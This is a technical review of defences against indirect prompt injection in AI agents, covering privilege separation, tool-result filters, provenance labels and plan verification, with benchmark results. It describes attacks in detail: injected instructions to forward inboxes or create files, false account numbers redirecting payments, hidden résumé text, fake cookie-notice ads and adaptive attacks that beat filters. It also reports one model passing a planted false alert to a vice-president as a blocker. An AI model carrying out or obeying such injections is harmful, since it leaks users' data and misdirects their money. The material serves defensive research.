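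Utility held steady here, but this was an easy test of it. The instructions describe the right product by its features and price, so the agent loses little if it can't read the reviews. Reviews would matter more to a shopper who wanted to know whether a coat runs small. The undefended agent also succeeded only about a fifth of the time, so a loss would be harder to detect.

The calendar agent, which arranges meetings by email, better illustrates how the parts work together. The quarantined model reads the email thread but can't see the user's calendar. It returns a list of proposed times to the planner and a description of the meeting, which the software stores in an opaque variable. The planner can see the calendar but not the emails, and decides whether to accept a time or suggest others. If it suggests others, a third model writes the reply using only the user's original request and the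 new times. Once the two sides agree, the software inserts the description into the calendar entry without showing it to the planner.

The researchers tested this on 100 pairs of simulated people and put a secret code in the description of every calendar event. The malicious correspondent claimed to be trustworthy and asked for the week's calendar data, including every event description. The undefended agent sent at least one secret code in 63 of the 100 pairs, and the defended agent sent none. Benign utility was 90% without the defence and 91% with it, a difference of one pair.

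The defended agent still reveals something about the calendar. Every time it proposes or accepts a slot, the other person learns that the user is free then, and someone who keeps negotiating could learn a good deal about the user's week. *Trident* has the same gap, because its budgets limit what information can pass from untrusted content to the planner, but not what the agent tells outsiders.

### Fixing a bug without reading the bug report

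The third agent receives a bug report for a software project and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The test cases come from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 problems from real projects, where a patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. The first version of the experiment used the 247 cases about bugs and left out requests for new features. The researchers added to each report an instruction to ignore the bug and create a file called `pipipi.py`.

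The quarantined model reads the report and can search a read-only copy of the code, but it can't edit anything. It returns two fields, as in this example:

```json
{ "file_index": 41, "lines": [120, 121, 134] }
```

The first field, `file_index`, identifies the file containing the bug by its position in an alphabetical list of the project's files. It uses a number instead of the more natural file name because a name is a string. Ordinary code then uses the same list to turn the number back into a name. In a project with 1,000 files, this field carries about 10 bits of information.

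The second field, `lines`, gives the line numbers where the bug appears. Each number carries about 11 bits if the file has 2,000 lines. The first version defines this field only as a list of whole numbers, so the code that checks it would also need to limit the list's length to rule out an encoded message.

That code then adds settings that the developer chose in advance, so none of them comes from the bug report. `line_slack` sets how far around the reported lines the planner should look, `max_patch_lines` limits the size of the patch and `allowed_actions` lists what the planner may do. `image_name`, `workdir`, `setup_cmd` and `test_cmd` specify the software environment, the working folder and the commands that set up and test the project.

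The quarantined model can also save evidence, such as search results and error traces. The evidence is free text, so the software keeps it for human auditors and never shows it to the planner.

The planner opens the file, reads the code around the given lines, makes a small change and runs the tests, then tries again if they fail. It treats the file as a strong hint and may edit others, because some bugs involve several files. The planner reads the project's own code as trusted text, so the design does not protect against an attacker who can plant instructions in a code comment.

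No attack succeeded against the defended agent in either version, but that agent fixed far fewer bugs than the undefended one. In the revised version, which used GPT-5.2 on 180 cases, the share of correct patches was 68.3% for the undefended agent and 45.0% for the defended one. That is about two thirds of the undefended agent's rate, compared with less than a third in the first version. The model and the set of cases both changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the design. The first version also measured bug fixing with the injection present for the defended agent but not for the undefended one, so part of the drop in that version could have come from injections that confused the quarantined model.

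The loss probably occurs mainly because, as the designers say, the planner no longer has the report's explanation of the bug. A calendar agent needs only the time to schedule a proposed meeting, and it can copy the description without understanding it. But a line number shows where a bug is, not what is wrong. Suppose a shop's software rounds prices down when it should round to the nearest cent. The planner would open the right file and find rounding code that runs without errors and may pass all the existing tests. It would have to guess that the rounding was the problem, and then which kind the user wanted. If the quarantined model chose the wrong file, the planner couldn't check that choice against the report.

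The 0% attack success rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the injections in the first version were all fixed messages in plain language, and none encoded an instruction in slots or line numbers. The experiments confirm that the software kept plain text out, but only the argument from data types supports the claim that it would also stop encoded instructions.

### Letting the planner write the questions

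In all three case studies, a developer decided in advance what the planner would need to know. *Trident* lets the planner ask its own questions as it goes. It can ask a yes-or-no question, sort a document into categories, select from a list of candidates or count something up to a maximum. It can also combine several questions in one form. The software rejects any form that requests verbatim text in an answer the planner can read, and it keeps any answer with an unlimited range in an opaque variable.

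This flexibility helps with tasks that a planner can't complete without seeing untrusted content. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, and untrusted content determines part of the plan in 43 of them. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, Trident's agent completed 60.7% of the tasks and CaMeL completed 7.4%. The comparison somewhat favours Trident because its agent can ask the user to approve an action that its policy doesn't cover, and every such request was approved in the tests, while CaMeL stops when its policy blocks an action.

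Trident's designers examined 48 failed runs and found only one in which the planner had needed text it wasn't allowed to see. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. In another 18, either the quarantined model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped too early. These were mostly office and banking tasks, and a few well-chosen questions can cover what matters in an email more easily than in a bug report.

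The tests also show that an attacker can succeed without getting a sentence to the planner. The designers searched everything the planner had read for pieces of the injected text. They found none longer than 46 characters, and every piece of 24 characters or more also appeared in runs without an attack or in the planner's own proposals. Yet 4.1% of attacks on the GPT-4.1 agent succeeded when every approval request was granted. Most successful attacks across the four models came from tasks in which the user had asked the agent to do whatever an email required, so the attacker's request looked like one more thing to do. No attack succeeded when a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

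### What the method leaves to developers

Type-directed privilege separation requires a developer to design each handoff manually, and its designers admit that finding one that keeps the agent useful can be hard. It also requires at least two models with separate inputs, while an ordinary agent needs only one. These demands are reasonable for a product that does one job, such as scheduling, but a general assistant would need a new handoff for every kind of task. Trident reduces the design work but doesn't eliminate it, since its designers still wrote some common forms and the policies for their benchmarks themselves.

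The method doesn't protect against misleading values either. The designers give the example of an agent that trades shares based on social media, which an attacker could influence by posting many negative comments about a company. The agent would sell the company's shares even though every value passed on had the right type.

Developers also have a strong incentive to relax the restriction. The obvious way to recover the lost bug fixes is to add a field for a one-sentence summary of the bug, but an attacker could use that field to send the planner an instruction.

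## Extraction that still passes text

Many tasks need names, addresses or whole passages, so many extraction layers pass strings to the planner. Suppose a developer adds a `note` field of up to 200 characters to the invoice handoff, for anything unusual in the supplier's email. At eight bits per character, this field can carry 1,600 bits, compared with about 17 for the whole original handoff, so it has room for a request to forward the inbox to an auditor.

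Software can ensure that every reply follows the new schema, with a `note` of at most 200 characters, but the schema doesn't restrict the note's content. The planner is now safe only if the quarantined model filters out the instruction, so the original handoff's guarantee no longer holds.

A stricter format can still let an instruction through. If a field for an email address requires some text, an @ sign and a domain, it rejects ordinary sentences but accepts `forward-whole-inbox-to-auditor@mail.example`. A planner may well ignore the instruction in an address like this, but nothing guarantees that it will. File names and meeting titles leave an attacker even more room for instructions.

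Types can still show who probably wrote a value. Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, point out that an email tool returns the sender in a separate field, while injected instructions arrive in free text such as the body. Their system normally lets an agent send to an address from a sender field, but not to one that appeared only in a body. The type limits where an action can go, even if the text is unsafe to read.

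### ParseData and CheckTool

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, describe an extraction layer that does pass text. Its first part, ParseData, relies on the fact that tools often return more than an agent needs. An agent that wants a colleague's email address might call a contacts tool and also receive a phone number, a postal address and a comments field, where an attacker could have written instructions. ParseData works in three steps:

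1. The agent chooses a tool call. Before the tool runs, ParseData asks the model what data it expects, in what format and within what logical limits. A date might have to follow the pattern YYYY-MM-DD, and an age might have to lie between 0 and 120.
2. The tool runs. A second prompt gives the model the result and the list of expected data. It tells the model to ignore any instructions in the result and return only the listed values, with "None" for any it can't find.
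3. The agent continues with those values and never sees the original result.

The list exists before the result arrives, so text in that result can't add an item to it. But the format and limits exist only in the prompt, and the model that applies them also reads the attacker's text. Yu and colleagues argue that an injected instruction can't satisfy such requirements. That is true of a date, provided the model applies the rule, but not of a calendar entry's description. In one of their examples, the user asks for a summary of each appointment's description, and one of those descriptions contains the attacker's text, so ParseData would have to request that field.

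CheckTool, the second part, deals with long passages like these. It gives the passage to the model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If there is no call, the agent receives the passage unchanged. If there is one, the software either rejects the passage or returns it to the model with the name of the tool and an instruction to remove the words that triggered the call.

Because CheckTool looks for an effect on the model, it might catch an instruction with unfamiliar wording. But a passage that triggers no call during the test could still trigger one later, when the agent reads it in a longer conversation. The test also can't distinguish an attacker's instruction from an item on the user's own to-do list. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither part detects a false value in the right format, such as an attacker's email address in place of a doctor's.

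### Results for three models

Yu and colleagues tested both parts on AgentDojo with three open models. The table shows benign utility and then the attack success rate under the strongest of their three attacks. It includes AgentDojo's tool filter, a simple defence that limits an agent to tools it chose in advance.

| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 70B | qwen3-32b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% / 26.4% | 49.5% / 22.2% | 83.5% / 29.8% |
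| Tool filter | 64.9% / 5.7% | 44.3% / 5.6% | 72.2% / 7.9% |
| ParseData alone | 54.6% / 4.5% | 38.1% / 1.7% | 63.9% / 2.0% |
| CheckTool alone | 53.6% / 2.4% | 33.0% / 2.3% | 42.3% / 2.1% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5% / 0.5% | 28.9% / 0.0% | 45.4% / 0.1% |
| CheckTool, then ParseData | 44.3% / 0.3% | 27.8% / 0.2% | 37.1% / 0.0% |

With ParseData followed by CheckTool, attack success for qwen3-32b fell from 29.8% to 0.1%, or from 283 of the 949 attack cases in the later version of AgentDojo to one. But benign utility fell from 83.5% to 45.4%, or from 81 of the 97 user tasks to 44.

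Replacing the tool filter with the two-part method would stop about 8 more attacks in every 100 on qwen3-32b, but the agent would fail about 27 more tasks in every 100 when there was no attack. Few people would accept that for an assistant that rarely receives a malicious email, though it might make sense for one that can move large sums of money.

Yu and colleagues report summary figures that make the method look better than this. They divide attack success by utility under attack, and that ratio is close to zero for any method that stops nearly every attack, even if it also stops half the user's tasks. Their average attack success rates also include the run without an attack, which counts as 0% and lowers every average by a quarter.

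The ablation, which tests each part separately, suggests that ParseData and CheckTool miss different attacks. Each alone let through between 1.7% and 4.5% of attacks, and together they let through at most 0.5%. They also seem to make different mistakes on harmless data. For gpt-oss-120b and Llama, the combination completed fewer tasks than either part alone. For qwen3-32b, it completed slightly more than CheckTool alone, perhaps because ParseData had already shortened the text, so CheckTool had less to damage.

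### Why reasoning had opposite effects

Of the three models, qwen3-32b reasons longest before it answers. Yu and colleagues think this helped ParseData, because the model has to work out what the agent's next step requires and then recognise it in the result. Results from a variant that also gives the model the whole conversation fit this explanation. Benign utility rose from 63.9% to 72.2% for qwen3-32b, but fell by 2 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 38.1% to 25.8% for Llama. The extra context apparently helped the strongest reasoner but distracted the other two models.

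CheckTool works best when the model finds nothing to act on in an ordinary passage. A model that thinks about the passage for longer is more likely to find a possible action. An invoice's due date, for example, might suggest making a payment or setting a reminder. According to Yu and colleagues, the model then mistakes normal data for a trigger and removes information that the task needs.

The evidence that CheckTool does harm is stronger than the evidence that ParseData helps. CheckTool alone cut qwen3-32b's completed tasks by about half. The model completed more tasks under the strongest attack (57.9%) than with no attack (42.3%), possibly because an injection gives it an obvious passage to remove, so it leaves the rest alone.

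With ParseData alone, qwen3-32b completed the most tasks, but it had also completed the most with no defence. It kept 77% of its undefended utility, the same as Llama, while gpt-oss-120b kept 88%. The three models also differ in much more than reasoning, so a better test would run one model at several levels of reasoning.

### Sanitising filters against attackers who adapt

All three attacks in these experiments were fixed templates. One puts "TODO" before the attacker's request, another tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, and the strongest is disguised as an important message from the user. Each openly asks for an action, and Yu and colleagues didn't rewrite any of them to get past ParseData or CheckTool. Tests of similar layers give the best indication of what would happen if an attacker rewrote them.

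In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to delete injections and copy everything else. They took about 19,000 ordinary pairs of instruction and text, inserted a second instruction into the text, and trained the model to return the text without it. When a tool returns structured data, their software filters each field name and value separately, then rebuilds the structure. The output therefore keeps a valid form even when the filter mishandles the content.

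An early version of DataFilter, which didn't receive the user's request, stopped every AgentDojo attack by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, including harmless instructions that some tasks needed. The final version receives the request, so it can keep relevant items such as those on a to-do list. With GPT-4o, it reduced benign utility only from 81.4% to 79.4%, and it adds less than 0.6 seconds per task.

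The Sanitizer, a tool-output firewall by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, needs no special training. A general-purpose model receives the user's task and each tool result, and rewrites the result without anything that looks like an injection. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, benign utility was 74.1% and no attack succeeded.

Both filters did much worse against adaptive attacks.

| Filter | Test | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, adaptive attacks |
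|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | GPT-4o; attacker knows the defence | at most 1.2% | 83% |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o-mini; attacker learns only which attempts succeed | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Sanitizer | Slack tasks; three-stage attack | 0% | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | Slack tasks; three-stage attack | 8.0% | 75.5% |

The 83% comes from Wang and colleagues, who used the automated search from *The Attacker Moves Second*. They call its assumptions an unrealistic but useful worst case. Handwritten attacks, including some that addressed DataFilter by name, succeeded at most 1% of the time, so beating the filter took effort. But Ma and colleagues, who ran the GPT-4o-mini test, almost tripled the success rate with only six rounds of rewriting and without knowing which defence they faced.

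Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved to a stronger attack only when a weaker one failed. They began with AgentDojo's existing templates, then disguised the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes beside an obvious decoy. Finally, a language model rewrote the injection up to ten times using feedback from the defence. They think the Sanitizer outperformed PromptArmor because it rewrites the whole result, while PromptArmor has to find and remove the suspicious text. They designed the Sanitizer themselves, so an outside team might find more ways past it.

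In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used 100 question-answering examples to train a model to write injections. They then tested seven defences for a small open model, including DataFilter and PromptArmor, on 13 benchmarks. None combined high utility with a low attack success rate.

These filters fail partly because an attack can read like legitimate content. Wang and colleagues found that some successful injections posed as a necessary step in the user's task. Ma and colleagues found that filters were weakest when the user left the choice of action to the document, since the attacker could then write the injection as ordinary data. For such tasks, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded about half the time against DataFilter and two other filters.

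Another approach is to remove only instructions meant for an AI. *CommandSans* (2025) labels each token according to whether it belongs to such an instruction. In its example email, it keeps requests for the recipient to post an application and make a payment, but removes a note to "my email assistant". But *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, includes instructions that models act on even though the wording addresses a human reader and never mentions AI.

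Results on realistic documents are also uncertain. *PARSE* (2026) tested a sanitiser on real enterprise documents with camouflaged attacks. The reduction in attack success was not statistically significant after correction for the study's seven comparisons, and the study did not test attackers who knew how the sanitiser worked.

### Summarising an email that is itself the attack

Suppose the user asks for a summary of a supplier's latest email, and the whole email is a request to forward the inbox to an auditor before making any payment. ParseData can't filter out much of the text, because the agent needs the body of the email to summarise it. Yu and colleagues give email summaries as the reason they built CheckTool.

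If the email triggers a tool call during the test, CheckTool removes the request and leaves nothing to summarise. The agent might then tell the user that the email was empty, even though the user would most want to know that someone claiming to be the supplier had asked for the whole inbox. If the email doesn't trigger a call, the planner receives it word for word. Rewriting the email wouldn't help either, because an accurate summary has to mention the request. An email from the user's manager asking for a report by Friday also makes a request, and a summary that left it out would be useless.

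An attacker can also target the summary itself. The email might state that customers must confirm their bank details at a certain web address. The assistant would pass this on to the user without making an extra tool call, so CheckTool would have nothing to detect. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks whose goal aligns with the user's task as a fundamental challenge for defences. On a summarisation benchmark, Yin and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a specially trained model, while their trained attacker succeeded 94% of the time on a single attempt.

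Even a model that is good at spotting commands may accept a false statement. *ClawSafety* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with false alerts on similar web dashboards. The model refused an alert that told it to update a deployment history. It accepted another that only stated that an infrastructure fingerprint didn't match the live system, and called the mismatch a "hard blocker" in a report to a vice-president.

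The planner doesn't need to read the email to provide a plain summary, so withholding the email from it is safer than filtering. Under the dual-LLM pattern, the summary can go to the user in a variable the planner can't read, so nothing in the email can make the agent forward the inbox. The summary could still contain the false claim about bank details, and the user would have to judge it as they would the original email. Lim and colleagues likewise treat injected text in an answer as something that checking an action's target can't prevent.

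The opaque variable is no longer enough if the user asks the assistant to do whatever the email requires, because the planner has to know something about the email's contents.

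## False values in the correct format

Numbers, fixed choices and opaque variables can keep an attacker's sentences from reaching the planner, but they don't ensure that a value is true. If an attacker changes the account number in the supplier's email, the false number can still pass every format check.

### The payment to Doctor John

A data-flow attack leaves the planned actions unchanged but corrupts the values they use. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this, because it restricts which calls can run but not which arguments they receive.

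Yu and colleagues give an example that their own defence, ParseData and CheckTool, would miss. A user asks an agent to pay Doctor John. The agent looks up the doctor's email address, finds text stating that it is `hacker@gmail.com`, and sends the payment there. The agent uses only the tools the task requires, and the false address has the format of a real one.

An attacker can produce a false value by stating it or by instructing the quarantined model to return it. Both are data-flow attacks if the planned actions stay the same.

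A person who reads ordinary misinformation still has to decide whether to act on it, while an agent under a data-flow attack puts the false value straight into an action that runs with the user's permissions. The distinction is less clear when the value only appears in the agent's answer, as when one of AgentDojo's attacks makes a travel assistant praise a particular hotel. Microsoft's FIDES isn't designed to prevent such attacks, since they neither change the agent's actions nor leak private data.

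*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) distinguishes false values from the problem described earlier, in which a user's request lets a document determine what the agent does. For example, if a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, an attacker can control the agent's actions through a fake guide that contains no hidden command.

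Resistance to injected instructions doesn't seem to carry over to false values. In the data-injection study discussed earlier, an undefended GPT-5.2 agent resisted almost all of AgentDojo's standard instructions, but attacks using falsified data succeeded about half the time. Yu and colleagues note that AgentDojo mainly tests for unauthorised tool calls, and they knew of no comprehensive benchmark for redirected values. A near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist false values and, for example, pay the right doctor.

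### Inflated ratings from résumés

Even a tightly restricted field can contain a false value. Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), tested an extractor at the job site Indeed. The extractor rates a résumé on each of an employer's criteria with a whole number from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing in the résumé suggests the candidate meets the criterion. OpenAI's structured-output feature enforces the format, so each rating carries about 2.3 bits and no text.

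Some job seekers on the site had already hidden messages in tiny white type in their résumés, telling an AI to recommend them. Akdemir and Levy prepared ten similar messages and tested them on five OpenAI models with twelve prompting methods and two output formats, for a total of 1,200 experiments with 485 ratings each. They counted an attack as successful if it produced a statistically significant reduction in the share of 0 ratings.

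| Model | Attack success, all methods | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 0% | 10% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% | 0% | 40% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 0% | 60% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 20% | 90% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 0% | 100% |

The most effective prompting method put the résumé in a user message, marked it as untrusted, and warned the model immediately before and after it that the candidate was attempting manipulation. Attacks then succeeded in 2 of 50 experiments with either output format, all against gpt-4.1-nano. With no warnings or markings, they succeeded in 17 to 27 of 50, depending on the output format and where the résumé appeared in the prompt.

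The second output format added a true-or-false field for reporting a manipulation attempt. Across all prompting methods, attacks succeeded in 22.5% of experiments with this field and 30.3% without it. The field may have helped by making the model look for manipulation, but it made no difference with the two strongest methods.

Akdemir and Levy conclude that the right combination of model and prompt can be completely robust against the attacks they tested. But their measure could miss small effects. If about a third of ratings are 0 before an attack, as in their full dataset, a fall in that share of less than about five percentage points wouldn't be statistically significant with 485 ratings. Five points is about one changed rating for every two résumés, and the study's correction for multiple comparisons raised the threshold further. Akdemir and Levy also didn't adapt their messages to each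 defence or measure how the warnings affected the overall quality of the ratings.

A warning about hidden instructions would not stop an applicant from inventing a qualification. The extractor would give the applicant a high rating because it had read the résumé correctly.

### Branch steering

False values can also determine which of the planned actions run. Computer-use agents operate a computer by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. In the version of CaMeL that Foerster and colleagues built for such agents, a quarantined vision model processes the screen and returns values that the planner's program requests, such as whether a cookie notice is visible and where its button is. The program uses those values to choose which branch to run and where to click.

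In a branch-steering attack, a deceptive element on the screen makes the agent take a branch already in its plan. Foerster and colleagues tested advertisements that imitated cookie notices. Web-browsing plans routinely include a step for accepting cookies, so the agent could click the advertisement and reach the attacker's website without departing from its plan.

The invoice program has a similar weakness because a false `already_paid` value stops the payment. Computer-use plans have many more such branches. Each plan had an average of 24 that depended on a model's output about the screen, compared with about two in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo.

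The fixed plan still limits the damage. A single false answer can send the agent to a malicious website or a dead end. An attacker can redirect a bank transfer only if the plan already includes one and the agent is logged in to the bank. The attacker must also falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the locations of the recipient field and the confirmation button.

### How well two redundancy checks held

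Foerster and colleagues tested two ways of checking the vision model's answers. In the first, a separate model looks for mismatches between the proposed click and the page's Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured description of the page. An example of a mismatch is a supposed cookie button inside an advertising frame. In the second, a model from another company compares the screenshot with the vision model's answer.

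| Check | Checking model | Fake cookie notices caught | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Second opinion | GPT-5 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The table doesn't show which check is better, because the samples are small and the second check was tested against a more advanced advertisement that could also change part of the page structure. Both checks caught only about half of the attacks, which is poor protection when an advertisement may appear on thousands of screens.

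The false alarms would also be a nuisance. Each check raised a false alarm on three of the eight Chrome tasks, counting up to five attempts per task. All but one came from mistaking a real cookie notice for a fake, and in the other case the first check mistook a spreadsheet cell for a malicious overlay. Adding the second opinion increased the cost of running the 17 tasks from $5.40 to $18.37.

The researchers also altered an image so that the vision model chose the wrong link and gave a plausible reason for it. The attack evaded both checks, even when they were set to accept many false alarms.

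Asking a narrower question sometimes worked better than independent verification. Some attacks failed because the plan specified a button, while the advertiser could supply only a picture and a link. Foerster and colleagues suggest limiting searches to specific types of element, which would leave an attacker fewer ways to supply a false answer.

### CaMeL's tags and policies

Both redundancy checks depend on a model detecting something that looks wrong, but a false account number can look normal. The main alternative is to track each value's provenance (the sources it came from) and restrict what an agent may do with values from untrusted sources.

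CaMeL attaches two tags, *Sources* and *Readers*, to every value. Nikolaou and colleagues explain that each policy is a Python function that examines a requested call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

A simplified policy for the invoice might look like this:

```python
TRUSTED_SOURCES = {"user", "company_supplier_record"}

def check_payment(recipient):
    if recipient.sources.issubset(TRUSTED_SOURCES):
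        return "allow"
    return "deny"
```

When the quarantined model extracts an account number from the email, the email remains one of the number's sources, so the policy refuses the payment whether the number is genuine or false. If the agent gets the number from the company's own record for that supplier, the policy allows the payment. This policy checks only the recipient, so the amount can still come from the email. An attacker could therefore inflate the bill, but the money would still go to the supplier.

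The Readers tag limits who can receive private information. In the earlier example of Bob's altered address, a policy can block the email if the attacker isn't among the document's permitted readers, even though the address is correctly formatted and the user asked for the email.

CaMeL blocks attempts to leak data through an altered recipient address or file name only when the change breaks a policy, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) presents it as blocking such attempts. If the attacker replaced the document's name with that of another file Bob may read, a policy that checked only who may read the file would let the agent send the wrong one.

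### FIDES's labels on the invoice

Microsoft's FIDES also gives each value an integrity label, which indicates whether an untrusted person could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which indicates who may read it. The simplest labels, given in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), are trusted or untrusted for integrity and public or secret for confidentiality. For confidentiality, FIDES can also use a list of permitted readers.

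For the invoice, the labels might be:

| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Account number in the email | Untrusted | User, supplier |
| Account number in the company's record | Trusted | User, accounts staff |
| Note comparing the two numbers | Untrusted | User |

The note shows how FIDES combines labels. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read all of its sources may read the result. Tool results also take on the labels of the tool's inputs, so if the agent searched the company's record using a supplier name from the email, the account number it found would be untrusted. Searching with the name in the user's request avoids this.

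Labels can quickly stop an ordinary agent from doing anything useful, because once its planner reads the supplier's email, every later decision may depend on untrusted text and a strict policy blocks the payment tool. FIDES avoids this by moving a value into an opaque variable when showing it would make the planner's context untrusted. The planner can still see trusted fields in the same result, and its decision to call the payment tool remains trusted.

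*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. This would block a payment to the account number in the email. The second lets the agent send information only to people who are allowed to read it. That policy would limit what an injection could leak, but wouldn't prevent the injection on its own.

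However, the FIDES experiments used a weaker version of the first policy. For payments, this version checked whether the decision to call the tool was trusted but ignored the labels on the arguments. An agent could therefore make a trusted decision to pay the supplier but send the money to an account number from an untrusted email. The tests show that FIDES can stop an attacker from adding a payment, but they don't show that it can stop an attacker from redirecting a payment the user requested.

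On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies off. None succeeded with the policies on. AgentDojo's automatic check had counted three successes, but the designers inspected them and concluded that they weren't real injections.

The next table shows benign utility in AgentDojo's four settings.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies (GPT-4o) | Ordinary agent, policies on (GPT-4o) | FIDES, policies on (GPT-4o) | FIDES, policies on (o1) |
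|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 50% of tasks with its policies on. An ordinary agent completed 42% under the same policies and 84% without them, so hiding untrusted values recovered only a small part of the utility lost to the policies. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's average rose to 61%, largely because o1 used the variables more reliably.

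Some of the remaining failures were intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but FIDES blocks most banking actions once its planner has read an untrusted file.

The experiment also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could appear. A company labelling its own data wouldn't have a list of future attacks.

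Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents. The framework automatically passes labels through tool calls and applies policies before a sensitive tool runs.

### Showing the user where a value came from

A policy that refuses every payment to an account number from an email will also refuse many genuine payments. Prompt Flow Integrity, a system by Kim and colleagues, asks the user instead. Like the dual-LLM pattern, it keeps untrusted values in opaque variables such as `#DATA0` and has a second agent with restricted permissions read them.

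If the planner tries to use `#DATA0` in an action that the restricted agent isn't allowed to take, the software alerts the user. For the invoice, the alert would show the account number, the email that contained it and the payment that would use it. Ordinary code triggers the alert, so an attacker can't suppress it by manipulating a model.

Kim and colleagues measured how often agents completed tasks while remaining secure against attacks. Prompt Flow Integrity raised this rate from an ordinary agent's 27.8% to 55.7% on AgentDojo, and from 2.6% to 67.8% on a set of operating-system tasks. No attacks succeeded against Prompt Flow Integrity on either benchmark.

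A real user may not make such good decisions. Kim and colleagues assume that users aren't security experts and may not know which actions are safe, yet the alerts rely on their judgment. Seeing that an account number came from an email helps if the user can check it against the number on an earlier invoice, but it helps less with a first payment to a new supplier.

Users can also choose to trust all future data with the same source details. This reduces the number of alerts, but it could be risky if an attacker later took over the supplier's email account, because the false number would then come from a source the user had already approved.

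### Where provenance runs out

Someone has to write policies that define which sources are good enough for each action. Foerster and colleagues note that this requires expert knowledge and that no method exists for deriving the policies automatically. Users also differ in what they are willing to share, so one set of defaults won't suit everyone. A model could write policies for each user, but it might get them wrong.

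General policies reduce the work but may miss important details. The FIDES paper covers 27 tools with three policies. The policy for payments also applies to deleting files and booking hotels, and it does not restrict where the arguments come from. A company that wanted to prevent redirected payments would need to add a rule about the recipient's account number and decide how to handle suppliers not yet on record.

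For a new supplier, the email may be the only source of the account number, in which case the system can't make the payment without accepting a number that an attacker could have supplied. The FIDES paper suggests that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection detector has checked it, though it warns that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. This would be particularly risky for an invoice, because an injection detector can easily miss a false account number. Calling the supplier on a known phone number to confirm the account details would be safer, but someone would have to make the call.

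Policies are harder to apply to computer-use agents. A policy can refer to the recipient of an email or payment when the tool has a separate field for it. A click has only coordinates, and the same click might log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out of their system. They suggest that future systems translate clicks into meaningful actions, such as "pay this supplier", before applying a policy. The translation software would have to rely on the screen or the page structure, and an attacker may control part of both.

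## Checking an action against what the user asked for

CaMeL's and FIDES's policies depend on where a value came from. A verifier, a separate component that allows or refuses a proposed action or plan, can also check whether an action fits the task. To do this, it must compare the action with something an attacker can't change. Researchers have tried the user's request, a plan made from that request, the agent's behaviour when it can't take instructions from the untrusted text, and records the company already holds.

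Some of these designs let the agent read the supplier's email in full before it chooses an action. The agent can then respond to anything in the email, but it also reads injected instructions, so security depends on the check catching any resulting call.

### Analysing a whole plan before it runs

Assistants often use apps from outside developers, and a malicious developer controls an app's description as well as its output. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) describes an attack on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app separately. A user asked for the fare between two streets, and two installed apps could calculate it. One app's description contained an instruction to leave out its competitor, and the planner followed it.

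ACE avoids this by planning before any model sees the installed apps:

1. A model reads only the user's request and invents the apps it would need, such as one that reads a file and one that sends an email. Each has a name, a description, and types for its inputs and output.
2. The model writes a program that uses these imaginary apps, in a restricted version of Python.
3. Another model matches each imaginary app to an installed one. It considers one pair at a time, so an app's description can't argue against a competitor.
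4. Ordinary software analyses the program and rejects it if data could reach an app that isn't cleared to receive it.
5. The program runs, with each app in its own isolated environment. Software checks that every output has the expected type.

For the analysis in step 4, each app has a clearance, such as "personal" or "financial". If a program loads bank details and passes them to an email app with only a "personal" clearance, the analysis finds the problem without running the program. It also looks for indirect leaks, where a program reveals something about a secret without copying it, for example by writing "0" if the secret begins with 0 and "1" otherwise. ACE therefore treats everything inside a branch as if it contained the data that decided the branch. Li and colleagues don't formally prove that the analysis catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is too complex.

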